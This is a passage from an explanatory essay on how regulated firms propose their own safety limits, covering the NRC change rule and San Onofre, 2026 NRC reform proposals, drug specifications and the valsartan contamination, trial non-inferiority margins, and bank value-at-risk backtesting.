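KPBS, a San Diego broadcaster, reported that a small radiation leak in January 2012 led to the discovery of unusual damage to hundreds of tubes in nearly new generators. The NRC blamed the wear on vibration caused by the design changes, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*. The plant never restarted, and Edison closed it permanently in 2013 after a dispute over whether it was safe to run.

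Even after the leak, the NRC initially found in an inspection report that Edison had reviewed the design changes appropriately under the rule, according to Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*.

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the agency from within, was less satisfied. Its *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) examined how the agency had overseen the replacement and found that the 2009 inspection had missed shortcomings in Edison's evaluation. The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight* quotes the report's conclusion that there was "no assurance that NRC reached the correct conclusion" when it agreed that Edison needed no amendment. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the investigators that Edison should have requested an amendment.

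"No assurance" means that neither Edison's judgement nor the inspectors' check of it had settled whether the change needed approval. This is weaker than a finding that Edison broke the rule. NRC staff took up the Inspector General's points in a review of lessons from the case. In its summary of that review, the NRC (2015) listed 17 actions on topics that included better assurance that plants comply with the change rule.

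Requiring prior approval might not have saved San Onofre, because the agency whose inspectors accepted Edison's evaluation might also have approved an application for a license amendment. But a formal amendment would at least have made the agency examine the design before the generators were installed. The change rule also depends on foresight, since licensees must judge whether a change makes a malfunction more likely, and engineers who have not predicted a vibration will honestly conclude that it does not.

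Losing a power station cost Edison far more than most fines would have, but it lost the plant because the tubes wore out. If they had lasted, the same evaluation would probably have cost Edison nothing, because the NRC had already accepted it.

### Goals for maintenance

Operators have more freedom under 10 CFR 50.65, known as the maintenance rule. They must monitor equipment that matters for safety against goals they set without prior approval, and take corrective action when equipment misses a goal.

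For example, an operator might decide that an emergency generator should fail to start no more than once in 50 attempts. If it fails three times in 50, the operator has to find out why and fix the problem. The operator would be in violation if it did nothing about the missed goal, though missing it is not in itself a violation.

Because missing a goal leads to a repair and not a fine, an operator has less reason to set a loose one, though a looser goal still means fewer investigations. An inspector can spot a loose goal by comparing it with the operator's other paperwork. If the plant's risk assessment assumes that the generator fails once in 100 attempts, the operator will find it hard to defend a goal that allows one failure in 20.

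### Risk figures and new methods

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The largest result so far is the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of more than 550 pages from July 2026. The NRC estimates that the proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. The public comment period closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh told reporters he wanted the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

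The proposal would loosen the change rule in two ways. First, it would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change makes an accident or a malfunction at most minimally more likely. These would usually be estimates of the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and of a large, early release of radioactivity. Suppose a plant's estimated chance of core damage is 20 in a million a year, and a new valve would raise it to 20.2 in a million. The operator could offer the increase of 0.2 in a million as evidence that the added risk is minimal.

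The NRC would require the operator to use a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The operator would also have to preserve the plant's safety margins and independent layers of protection, and the other six criteria would still apply. The NRC argues that this would make decisions more consistent and let both sides concentrate on changes that matter. It already uses risk estimates elsewhere, including under the maintenance rule.

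An inspector can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "more than minimal". But a risk model covers only the failures its developers include, so it would not have revealed the vibration at San Onofre unless someone had first predicted how the new tubes would move.

The other change concerns calculation methods, and it could matter more. Suppose the fuel must not exceed 1,200 degrees in an accident, and the method in the safety report predicts 1,150. A newer method predicts 1,050. The plant has not changed, but the operator now has 150 degrees of margin instead of 50, and could use the extra margin to justify running the reactor at higher power. In 1999 the commission wanted to allow operators "only a small degree of flexibility in methods" when a new result was less cautious. An operator generally needs a license amendment to switch methods unless the NRC has already approved the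 new one for that use.

Under the proposal, the NRC could approve an operator's programme for testing its models, and the operator could then adopt new methods without seeking approval for each one. The programme would have to check that the software works correctly, that its predictions match reality, and that the operator understands how far they could be wrong. The NRC would approve a tailored process for each evaluation method, since no single process would suit every type of reactor.

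The NRC argues that computing has improved enormously since 1999 and that the present rule discourages operators from adopting more accurate tools. That is plausible, and an old method can overstate or understate the safety margin. But an operator has a commercial reason to look for methods that show more margin and little reason to look for ones that show less. A good testing programme could confirm that every new method was sound without detecting this bias in the operator's choice of methods to test.

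Other recent guidance also gives operators more discretion. In June 2026 the NRC endorsed, with some clarifications, a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, as an acceptable alternative to the change rule's criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. NEI (2024) appears to contain that method. The industry therefore wrote a test for deciding which changes need NRC approval, though the NRC had to accept the test first.

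Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes draft guidance on digital equipment that the NRC published in November. The draft guidance would remove wording that seemed to stop operators from making digital changes to the reactor protection system, which shuts a reactor down when a limiting safety system setting is reached.

### Companies that propose their own standard

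The July proposal would also let companies propose their own acceptance criteria in place of some of the NRC's detailed requirements. For example, an applicant could propose a different accident for its control system to withstand, instead of analysing the ones the NRC now prescribes. Nieh says the agency wants optional routes because rules written for large conventional reactors fit new designs badly. He calls the present system of individual exemptions inefficient and unpredictable.

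The NRC has already gone further for new reactors. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, a voluntary alternative to its older licensing rules. Campbell (2026), a lawyer writing in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that applicants under Part 53 propose their own measures of overall risk and the targets to meet. They therefore help to set the risk threshold as well as estimate the risk, and the NRC has to judge both. Part 53 still requires specific operating limits, including limits on the quantity of radioactive material in the reactor system if a release could exceed the safety criteria (eCFR).

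Even some advocates of nuclear innovation want the NRC to be careful. McGuire, who posted the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's comments on the July proposal, wrote that the agency must keep enough guardrails to protect health and the environment while it becomes more efficient. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NRC proposed another broad overhaul in September, for both existing plants and new applicants.

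### Dose limits without a duty to go lower

American licensees must currently keep radiation doses below the legal limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. A hospital whose workers receive 30 millisieverts a year can't defend itself merely by pointing to a limit of 50. The similar British duty also requires more than staying below a limit.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. The dose limits would stay, but licensees would have to take specified precautions that became stricter as a worker's potential dose approached the limit, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*. Unlike most of the changes for reactors, this proposal would reduce licensees' discretion, because the NRC would specify when a hospital had to act instead of leaving each hospital to decide what is reasonably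 achievable.

Nieh says the change removes ambiguity without lowering safety standards, and expects it to help companies design shielding for new reactors. The industry has long complained that complying with ALARA is expensive and uncertain. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects that workers and the public would receive higher doses "just to save the nuclear industry money", according to The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026). He notes that the NRC still accepts that no level of exposure is completely safe.

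Inspectors would find a stated trigger easier to enforce than a duty to be reasonable, but a licensee that had taken every required action would have no further legal reason to reduce its doses. How much doses rose would depend on where the NRC set the triggers and whether licensees kept their old habits.

In October 2026 the NRC also proposed changing how much radioactive material people can hold without a specific licence. The rule would replace the existing table of exempt quantities with one the NRC developed to decide which containers need warning labels. The NRC considers the new figures better matched to the risk. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) says some sources that now need specific permission may become exempt. People holding those sources without a licence would make no commitments to the NRC that inspectors could enforce.

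### Who will check the limits

An operator is more likely to stretch the change rule if asking for approval is slow. New hearing rules that the NRC published in November 2026 may reduce this incentive by speeding up approval. Licence amendments will generally go on a track with a schedule of about a year, and some amendments that use wording the NRC has already approved will move faster still, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). But faster approval also gives opponents of an amendment less time to find its flaws.

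The advisory committee that once questioned the 10 per cent figure will have a smaller role. A rule published in November 2026 would remove the wording that lets the NRC refer licence amendments to the committee, and would end the committee's power to recommend new regulations and receive an answer within 90 days. The NRC could still ask it for a particular review. Nieh says the change directs the committee's expertise to new and important safety issues, and the committee's chairman supports it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

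The NRC is also losing staff faster than usual, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows", as quoted in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Under the proposed testing programmes for new methods, each review would matter more because a single approval could cover many later decisions by the operator. If an inexperienced reviewer approved a weak programme, the operator could rely on it for years without asking the NRC again.

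## Manufacturer-proposed limits for medicines

A drug company, like an American reactor operator, proposes its own limits, gets a regulator to approve them, and then has to work out which later changes need approval too. But a reactor may run for decades without approaching a safety limit, while a drug company tests its products against its limits all the time. Breaches are therefore easier to find, as long as the company is testing for the right thing. (Some proposals for regulating AI models borrow from drug approval.)

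The most important limits are in the *specification*, which lists tests, the methods for doing them, and the acceptable results. A tablet's specification covers things such as how much active ingredient the tablet contains, how much of each impurity it may contain, and how quickly it dissolves. Companies write specifications using Q6A, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common standards for Europe, Japan and the United States. Three of the ICH's six original sponsors were industry associations, so the industry helped to write the standard by which regulators judge its proposals.

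The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) version of *Q6A Specifications* (2000) describes specifications as standards "proposed and justified by the manufacturer" that regulators then accept as conditions of approval. The guideline is not binding, and a company may justify its limits in another way, but it must meet the specification once the FDA has approved it.

### How a company justifies a number

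The company has to justify every test and limit. Its evidence includes development work, published standards, studies of how the drug changes in storage, and test results from the batches it gave to animals and patients. If patients in the trials took tablets containing up to 0.3 per cent of an impurity and came to no harm, that supports a limit of about 0.3 per cent. A company that wanted a limit of 1 per cent would need other evidence that the extra impurity was safe.

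A loose limit is easier to spot for a medicine than in a nuclear safety case, because the FDA can compare the limit with measured results. If a company's batches contain 0.1 per cent of an impurity, the FDA can ask why the company wants a limit of 1 per cent. Under Q6A, the company may consider theoretical tolerances, but should base the limit mainly on its actual results.

A company applying for approval has usually made only a few batches, which may not show how much the process will vary in normal production. Q6A therefore advises against setting limits tightly around the early results. It also calls for companies and regulators to review the first limits as more data arrive, and to tighten or loosen them accordingly.

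Drug companies complain that in practice the limits mostly get tighter. Two industry groups, EFPIA and Vaccines Europe, object in their *Position Paper on ICH Q6 Specifications* (2023) that limits come mainly from batch statistics, which may have little to do with what is safe and effective for patients. For example, if a company's early batches contain between 98.5 and 101.5 per cent of the stated dose, a regulator might approve a range of 97 to 103 per cent, even if 95 to 105 would work just as well for patients. A company with more consistent production therefore gets narrower limits, and may later have to throw away batches that would have harmed nobody.

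The complaint is reasonable if limits exist only to keep bad tablets away from patients. But an unusual result can also be the first sign that something has changed in the factory. A narrow limit forces the company to find out what happened, even when the tablets are probably fine.

### A tablet inside and outside its limits

In the United States, a tablet's approved range applies from the day the company releases it until its expiry date. A hypothetical tablet has a stated dose of 100 milligrams and an approved range of 95 to 105. It loses half a milligram a year over a shelf life of three years, and the laboratory's measurement may be half a milligram too high. To be confident that the tablet will still contain at least 95 milligrams at expiry, the company sets an internal lower limit of 95 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 97 milligrams for the reading on the day of release.

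One batch measures 96.2, which is inside the approved range but below the internal limit. The company should investigate before deciding what to do, because the tablets could fall to 94.7 before they expire. Another batch measures 94.2, and if that result is correct, the company can't sell the batch as it is. American manufacturing rules require it to investigate and then reject or reprocess the batch. If tablets already in pharmacies turn out to be below 95, the company has three working days to tell the FDA and will probably have to recall them.

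American and Japanese regulators treat the internal limit of 97 as a voluntary precaution by the company. European regulators require separate specifications for release and for shelf life where the two differ, so the limit of 97 would be binding in Europe.

A company can also ask the regulator for permission to run some tests only on selected batches, or to replace a test on the product with measurements of the process. Measuring the process can be safer, because testing a small sample can easily miss rare contamination. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated and the company tests 20, it has only about a 2 per cent chance of finding a contaminated vial. The FDA considers the temperature, pressure and time of sterilisation a more reliable guide to whether a batch is sterile than tests on the finished product.

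### Buying freedom with experiments

Companies also propose limits on how they make a drug. Traditionally a company might promise to mix a powder at 20 turns a minute for 20 minutes, and would need to go back to the regulator to do anything else. *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (2017), published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), gives it another option, the *design space*. This is the range of ingredients and settings that the company has shown will give a good product. Under the guideline, the company proposes the design space and the regulator assesses and approves it. The company can then work anywhere inside it without this counting as a change, but moving outside it would normally require going through the regulator's procedure for changes.

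To claim a whole range of settings, a company needs evidence about how the settings work in combination, not just tests of each one separately. Suppose a powder mixes well at 10 turns a minute for 20 minutes, which is 200 turns, and at 20 turns a minute for 15 minutes, which is 300. These results don't show that any speed from 10 turns a minute upwards will work with any time from 15 minutes upwards. That range includes 10 turns a minute for 15 minutes, which is only 150 turns and has not been tested.

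The company's application should also describe the settings it considered, explain why it included the ones it did, and list any it never varied. If the company did its experiments on small equipment, it has to justify applying the results to a full-sized factory. Regulators are supposed to reward understanding of the process, regardless of how much data the company submits. But the company does not have to find the point at which the process fails, so an approved design space can show that the product is good inside the boundary without showing how bad it gets just outside.

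A later ICH guideline, Q12, *Technical and Regulatory Considerations for Pharmaceutical Product Lifecycle Management* (2019), goes further by introducing *established conditions*, the parts of an application that are legally binding because product quality depends on them. The company must tell the regulator about any change to these conditions. The rest of the application is supporting information, which the company can depart from without reporting it, although inspectors may review what it did. The company proposes which parts are binding and how it will report changes to each, and the regulator approves both. The company therefore helps write the rule for its own changes, whereas 10 CFR 50.59 applies the same criteria to every American nuclear plant.

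EMA's *ICH guideline Q12 on technical and regulatory considerations* (2020) illustrates the bargain with three hypothetical companies that mix powder for tablets. The first has studied the process very little, the second has run detailed experiments, and the third has also installed an analyser that measures the mixture continuously.

| What the company controls | Little study | Detailed experiments | Continuous measurement |
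|---|---|---|---|
| Particle size of the active ingredient | 20–50 micrometres; prior approval to widen | 5–200 micrometres; notification to widen | 5–200 micrometres; notification to widen |
| Moisture in the active ingredient | Below 1%; notification to change | Changes need no report | Changes need no report |
| Mixing speed and time | 20 turns a minute for 20 minutes; notification to change | 10–20 turns a minute for 15–25 minutes; notification to go outside | Adjustments need no report |
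| Check that the powder is evenly mixed | Laboratory test; notification to change | No test at this step | Online analyser; prior approval to change the method |

The first company always gives the powder 400 turns. The second can give it from 150 to 500 turns under the terms the regulator approved. It has also dropped the test for even mixing, because its experiments showed little risk that the powder would separate. The third can choose speed and time freely, but it depends on the analyser, so it needs prior approval to change how the analyser works.

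This is a sensible trade if the experiments are sound, because the second company then knows much more about its process than the first and needs less supervision. But if the experiments missed something, the second company has more room to make mistakes and one fewer test to catch them.

A company can also agree with the regulator in advance on how it will make a particular change. For example, a company that expects to open a second factory can submit a protocol that lists the tests it will run on the new factory's tablets and the results that would be good enough. If the regulator approves the protocol and the tablets pass, the company can make the change with a lighter form of notice. If they fail, it has to use the ordinary procedure. Before making the change, the company must still check that no new information has made the original risk assessment out of date.

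These options rely on the company managing its own changes competently. ICH says a company needs an effective quality system across its whole supply chain to use them, but it doesn't ask regulators to carry out a special inspection first. If a later inspection finds problems with how the company handles changes, the company may lose some of its flexibility.

Not all regulators welcomed the idea. *ICH Q12 Transformational Product Life Cycle Management*, from ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, reports that the draft received more than 600 comments and that its drafters knew some regions might struggle to adopt all of it quickly. The European Medicines Agency's *Note on EU implementation of ICH Q12* (2020) said that the new way of choosing established conditions was incompatible with existing EU law on changes to medicines.

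### Which changes need permission

The American rule for changes to approved medicines sorts the changes by how much they could harm the drug's quality. Congress ordered a new system in 1997, and the FDA carried it out in 2004 with *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application*. The current text is in the eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*.

| Potential for harm | Example | When the company can start selling |
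|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Changing how it makes the active ingredient in a way that may affect impurities | After the FDA approves the change |
| Moderate | Relaxing a limit to match an official published standard | 30 days after the FDA receives notice, unless the FDA objects |
| Moderate, but in a category the FDA has cleared for faster use | Adding a test to the specification | As soon as the FDA receives notice |
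| Minimal | Adding another test method that is at least as good | At once, with a description in the next annual report |

A company usually needs prior approval to loosen a limit but only has to give notice to add a test. This makes it hard to weaken a specification a little at a time, whereas the American nuclear rule allows a reactor's margin to shrink that way. The approval requirement also gives companies some reason to ask for a generous limit at the start, since getting one later will be harder.

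The company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change before it sells the resulting product. If it uses the 30-day route and the FDA decides the change was major, the company must wait for approval. If the FDA later rejects a change that is already in use, it can order the company to stop distributing the product. For changes reported in the annual report, the company must give the date and the data it used to judge the effects, but the drug may have been on sale for months before anyone at the FDA reads about the change.

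As under the American reactor rule, the company is the first to decide which category a change belongs in, and it can't report a risk it hasn't thought of.

### The impurity in valsartan

Valsartan is a drug for high blood pressure. Zhejiang Huahai, a Chinese company, made the active ingredient and sold it to other companies. In November 2011, Huahai approved a new manufacturing process. According to the FDA's warning letter *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018), the company wanted to improve the process, increase its yield and lower costs. The new process also produced N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans.

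The approved specification had no test for NDMA, so a contaminated batch could still meet it. Companies further along the supply chain were also unlikely to notice the contamination. Under Q6A, a tablet maker doesn't normally test its tablets for impurities left over from making the active ingredient if those impurities are already controlled in the ingredient. This avoids duplicate testing, but it also meant that an impurity missing from the ingredient's specification would probably be missing from the tablet's too.

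In June 2018 a customer testing valsartan for leftover solvents told Huahai about an unknown peak. The test produces a graph on which each substance appears as a peak, and the unknown one turned out to be NDMA. Huahai had also seen an unidentified peak in the same region but dismissed it as noise. The graphs from batches it made in 2012 to check the new process also showed at least one unidentified peak there.

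FDA inspectors had already found problems at Huahai, but the contaminated valsartan still reached patients. *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* (Brennan, 2018) describes inspection reports that the agency sent to the company in November 2016 and May 2017.

The US rule on manufacturing changes requires prior approval for any change that may affect impurities. But Huahai hadn't considered that the solvent might break down into substances that help form NDMA, so an official who read only the company's assessment would not have learned of the danger. The steam generators at San Onofre raised the same problem.

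Huahai argued that predicting NDMA would have required going beyond normal industry practice, and that other companies had found it in their valsartan too. The FDA replied that normal practice may fall short of the law, and that Huahai's levels were much higher than those of the other manufacturers. According to Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination*, this reply contradicted an earlier statement by the FDA's leadership. Huahai's defence therefore has some force on the difficulty of predicting the reaction. It is much weaker on the unidentified peak, which was already visible on the graph and could have been investigated without any prediction.

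There was no limit for NDMA, so the FDA based its accusation against Huahai on a rule that treats a drug as "adulterated" if the manufacturer's methods fall short of good manufacturing practice. Huahai had failed to assess its new process properly or to consider whether it needed new tests. American law thus made the company answerable for missing limits as well as for breaches of existing ones, much as a British nuclear operator breaks its licence if its safety case is inadequate.

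In September 2018 the FDA placed Huahai on an import alert, which let the agency refuse the factory's drugs at the border. The agency could also withhold approval of new applications that named Huahai as a manufacturer. The warning letter stayed open for about three years, according to GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021). A global recall spread to two related drugs from at least ten companies.

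### Regulators choose the number

In December 2018 the FDA published its own limits for NDMA in valsartan and similar drugs. It based them on a daily intake of 96 nanograms (billionths of a gram), which it estimated would cause about one extra case of cancer for every 100,000 people who took that much every day for 70 years.

The figure of 96 nanograms a day comes from experiments on rats. A daily dose of about 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight gives half of them tumours. Regulators assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose, so they divide the dose by 50,000 to reduce the risk from one in two to one in 100,000. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, this gives 0.096 ÷ 50,000 × 50 = 0.000096 milligrams, or 96 nanograms. EMA's *Temporary interim limits for NMBA, DIPNA and EIPNA impurities* applies the same method to related chemicals.

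The largest daily dose of valsartan is 320 milligrams, or 320 million nanograms. A patient's daily intake of NDMA stays within 96 nanograms if the drug contains at most 96 ÷ 320,000,000 = 0.0000003, or 0.3 parts per million. The largest daily dose of candesartan, a similar drug, is 32 milligrams, so its limit is ten times higher, at 3 parts per million, for the same risk to the patient.

The recalled valsartan far exceeded this limit. FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products* estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, one of them might develop cancer as a result. That is 12.5 times the risk used to set the limit, from four years of exposure instead of 70. If risk rises in proportion to the total dose, those people would have been taking roughly 220 times the daily limit. The FDA expected the actual risk to most patients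 to be lower, since many took smaller doses.

Limits also changed when the FDA set them instead of companies. The FDA said that NDMA should not be in these drugs at all, and that it was tolerating small amounts for a short time to avoid a shortage. In March 2019 it went further for losartan, another blood pressure drug, which contained a related impurity called NMBA. It let some manufacturers sell the drug with up to 9.82 parts per million of NMBA, ten times the normal limit, until clean supplies returned in about six months. The exception looks sensible, because six months at the higher level gives a patient about 7 per cent of the NMBA that 70 years at the normal limit would, and untreated high blood pressure can cause heart attacks and strokes. But patients had to accept it because the manufacturers had failed.

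European regulators adopted the same limit of 0.3 parts per million for valsartan. EMA's *Sartans Article 31 referral* gave companies two years at that level, with a planned cut to 0.03 afterwards. The FDA has since extended its approach to many other drugs in which similar chemicals might form. Its *Recommended Acceptable Intake Limits for Nitrosamine Drug Substance-Related Impurities (NDSRIs)* (2023) recommends a limit for each, even where nobody has yet found the impurity in the drug. Companies still write specifications, but the regulator now supplies the safety limit for these impurities.

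### When the company's own test is wrong

Even the right limit doesn't help if the company measures badly. The warning letter to Huahai describes another ingredient, whose name the FDA withheld, with a specified limit for a probable carcinogen. In September 2016 a customer complained that two batches were over the limit, although Huahai's tests had shown both under it. The company found no clear laboratory error, but it did not check whether other batches had the same problem. It took the two batches back, reprocessed them and sold them outside the United States.

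Huahai later adopted a better test but didn't use it to recheck batches it had already released. The limit itself was not secret in this case. The customer found the problem only because it repeated the test itself, which many buyers have little reason to do when the seller provides a certificate. A dishonest company could record a passing result without testing, and its records would look the same as an honest company's unless somebody checked a sample or the raw data.

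### How much worse a new drug may be

Companies also propose thresholds for their clinical trials. If a good treatment already exists, it may be unethical to give some patients a placebo, so a company compares its new drug with the existing one. It often tries to show that the new drug is *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a stated amount. The company proposes this amount, the *non-inferiority margin*, before the trial.

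FDA guidance from 2016 defines two margins. The first, M1, is the whole effect that the old drug can safely be assumed to have compared with a placebo. If the new drug is worse than the old one by more than M1, it may be no better than a placebo. The second, M2, is the largest loss of effect that is medically acceptable. It can't be larger than M1 and is usually smaller.

Suppose the old drug prevented 6 heart attacks per 100 patients in earlier trials, with a range of uncertainty from 4 to 8. A cautious company takes the lowest value, so M1 is 4. Doctors think a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, so M2 is 2. In the new trial, patients on the new drug have 0.5 more heart attacks per 100 than those on the old one, with a range of uncertainty from 0.8 fewer to 1.8 more. The worst figure in that range, 1.8, is below 2, so the new drug passes.

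If the range extends to 2.6, which is above M2 but below M1, the drug probably works but may have lost too much of the old drug's benefit. The trial has therefore failed to show non-inferiority. The FDA has some discretion if the result is only slightly above M2 and well below M1, because M2 is a medical judgement. It has much less if the result is above M1, because the trial hasn't shown that the drug works. The company breaks no law by missing its margin, but it may have to run another trial or give up on the drug.

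A looser margin would also have made the trial cheaper. If the two drugs are equally good, a trial with a margin of 2 needs about four times as many patients as one with a margin of 4. A company therefore has a reason to argue that doctors would accept a larger loss, and the FDA has to judge that argument before the result is known. The estimate behind M1 could also be too high, because the old drug may work less well today than it did in trials 20 years ago, and a trial without a placebo can't detect this.

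A company can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design of an important trial before it begins, including the main outcome and the margin. The FDA can later go back on the agreement if a substantial scientific problem emerges that bears on the drug's safety or effectiveness. An agreement doesn't guarantee approval, but it makes it hard for the company to argue for a wider margin after seeing the results.

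Researchers can also change which outcome they present as a trial's main one. If a trial set out to reduce deaths and didn't, they might publish it as a study of hospital visits, which happened to fall. Public trial registers reveal such changes, because researchers enter their main outcome before the results are in. In *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked 323 published trials. Only 147 had been registered with a clear main outcome before the trial ended. In 46 of those, almost a third, the published main outcome differed from the registered one. Mathieu's team could work out the effect of the change in 23 of the 46, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant result.

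These were articles in medical journals, whose editors could have compared them with the public register but evidently often didn't. The FDA can check more easily, because a company seeking approval must submit the trial's protocol along with its results. A switched outcome is therefore more likely to mislead a doctor reading the article than an official deciding whether to approve the drug.

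## Bank capital set by the bank's own risk models

Large banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose, and regulators use the estimates to decide how much capital each bank must have. *Capital* is the money that shareholders have put into a bank or left in it, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. A bank with £100 million of loans and investments, £94 million of deposits and £6 million of capital can lose £6 million and still repay its depositors.

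Shareholders often want a bank to hold less capital than the public would choose, because deposit insurance and government rescues shift part of the cost of a failure onto other people. A bank can gain by understating its risk, but it makes or loses money every trading day, so a regulator can soon compare its forecast with the results. Those results show whether the bank's limit was realistic as well as whether the bank stayed within it, whereas tests on a tablet show only whether the tablet meets its limit.

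A bank that sets itself a generous limit, by forecasting large losses, must also hold more capital. Its losses will rarely exceed the forecast, but the capital requirement tempts it to forecast losses that are too small. The firm in the invented example, which sets its limit above the level at which it wants to run, loses nothing by loosening that limit.

### The 1996 formula

The forecast for trading is called *value at risk*, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1 per cent of days. If a bank's value at risk is £10 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. The figure does not measure how much more the bank could lose on those days.

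The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which then spelled its name "Basle", brings together bank supervisors and central banks to agree standards that national authorities put into effect. Banks had asked to use their own models instead of a standard formula, and in 1996 the committee agreed. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets the capital for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices, at whichever of these is larger:

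- the previous day's value at risk
- three times the average value at risk over the previous 60 business days.

The committee fixed some of the model's settings. The bank must use a 99 per cent confidence level, assume a shock equal to ten days of price movements, and use at least a year of past data. The bank chooses most of the other settings, including how to simulate the markets and how far to assume that gains in one market will offset losses in another. Supervisors can require it to run the model on a test portfolio.

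Suppose a bank's one-day value at risk averages £10 million. Banks typically convert this to a ten-day figure by multiplying by the square root of ten, about 3.16, rather than by ten, because good and bad days partly cancel out. The ten-day figure is £31.6 million, and three times that is about £95 million. The previous day's figure matters only if it exceeds three times the average, which could happen just after the bank takes on a very large position.

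Many banks objected to the factor of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need it. The committee replied that extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistics imply, that markets can change abruptly, and that many models simplify complex products such as options. It also acknowledged that a short run of data from a calm market can produce a very low estimate of risk. A bank can therefore follow every rule and still hold too little capital when markets become volatile.

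Later that year the committee tested the formula on the actual portfolios of several major banks. The Basle Committee (1996) reported that models would generally produce a lower capital requirement than the standard method, even with the factor of three. It kept the factor and considered the lower requirement a proper reward for spreading risks and building good models. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), two vice presidents at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, expected the amount of capital to change only modestly, but thought the new requirements would match banks' true risks more closely.

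### Counting the bad days

Supervisors check the models by *backtesting*, or comparing each day's trading result with the one-day value at risk for that day. A loss larger than the forecast is an *exception*. An accurate model should produce exceptions on 1 per cent of trading days, or 2.5 in a year of about 250 trading days.

An exception breaks no law, but under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank with too many exceptions has to multiply its value at risk by more than three. The table compares an accurate model with one that understates risk and covers only 97 per cent of days.

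| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiple | Chance with an accurate model | Chance with a 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | Under 0.1% | 22.1% |

An accurate model has a 10.8 per cent chance of five or more exceptions, so about one in nine banks with accurate models could face a higher multiple in a given year by chance. The 97 per cent model has a 12.8 per cent chance of fewer than five exceptions, which would spare the bank a higher multiple. Moving the cut-off to make one of these errors rarer would have made the other more common.

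If a model has five to nine exceptions, which the committee calls the yellow zone, the supervisor should raise the multiple unless the bank proves that the model is sound. The bank therefore bears the burden of proof, much as a British nuclear operator has to show that its plant is safe enough. At ten or more exceptions, the red zone, the supervisor should raise the multiple automatically in all but the most extraordinary circumstances. The supervisor can also forbid the bank to use a seriously faulty model.

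### What an understatement costs

If daily results follow a normal distribution, understating losses by only about a fifth is enough to reduce a model's coverage from 99 to 97 per cent. The bank in the example would then report £8.1 million instead of £10 million, and its capital requirement would fall from £95 million to £77 million.

After a year, the bank that understated its risk would probably have enough exceptions for the supervisor to raise its multiple. If the supervisor applied every increase in the table, the bank's average multiple would be about 3.63 and its requirement about £93 million. An honest bank would also have an occasional bad year, so its average multiple would be 3.05 and its requirement about £96 million. The bank that understated its risk would therefore still hold slightly less capital on average, after holding £18 million less while the exceptions accumulated.

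This follows because the committee meant the increases to be large enough to bring a faulty model back to the 99 per cent standard. They mostly cancel the advantage of a bad forecast and add little punishment. The rest of the deterrent has to come from the threat of losing permission to use the model altogether.

The count of exceptions can also miss large losses. A bank that forecast £10 million and lost £9 million a day for 20 days would lose £180 million without an exception. A loss of £11 million counts the same as one of £500 million, although the committee tells supervisors to consider the size when deciding how to respond. Fees can also hide exceptions. If a bank loses £11 million on its positions but counts £2 million in fees as trading income, it records a loss of only £9 million. The committee therefore urges banks to run a second test that leaves out fees and trading during the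 day.

### Let the bank name its maximum loss

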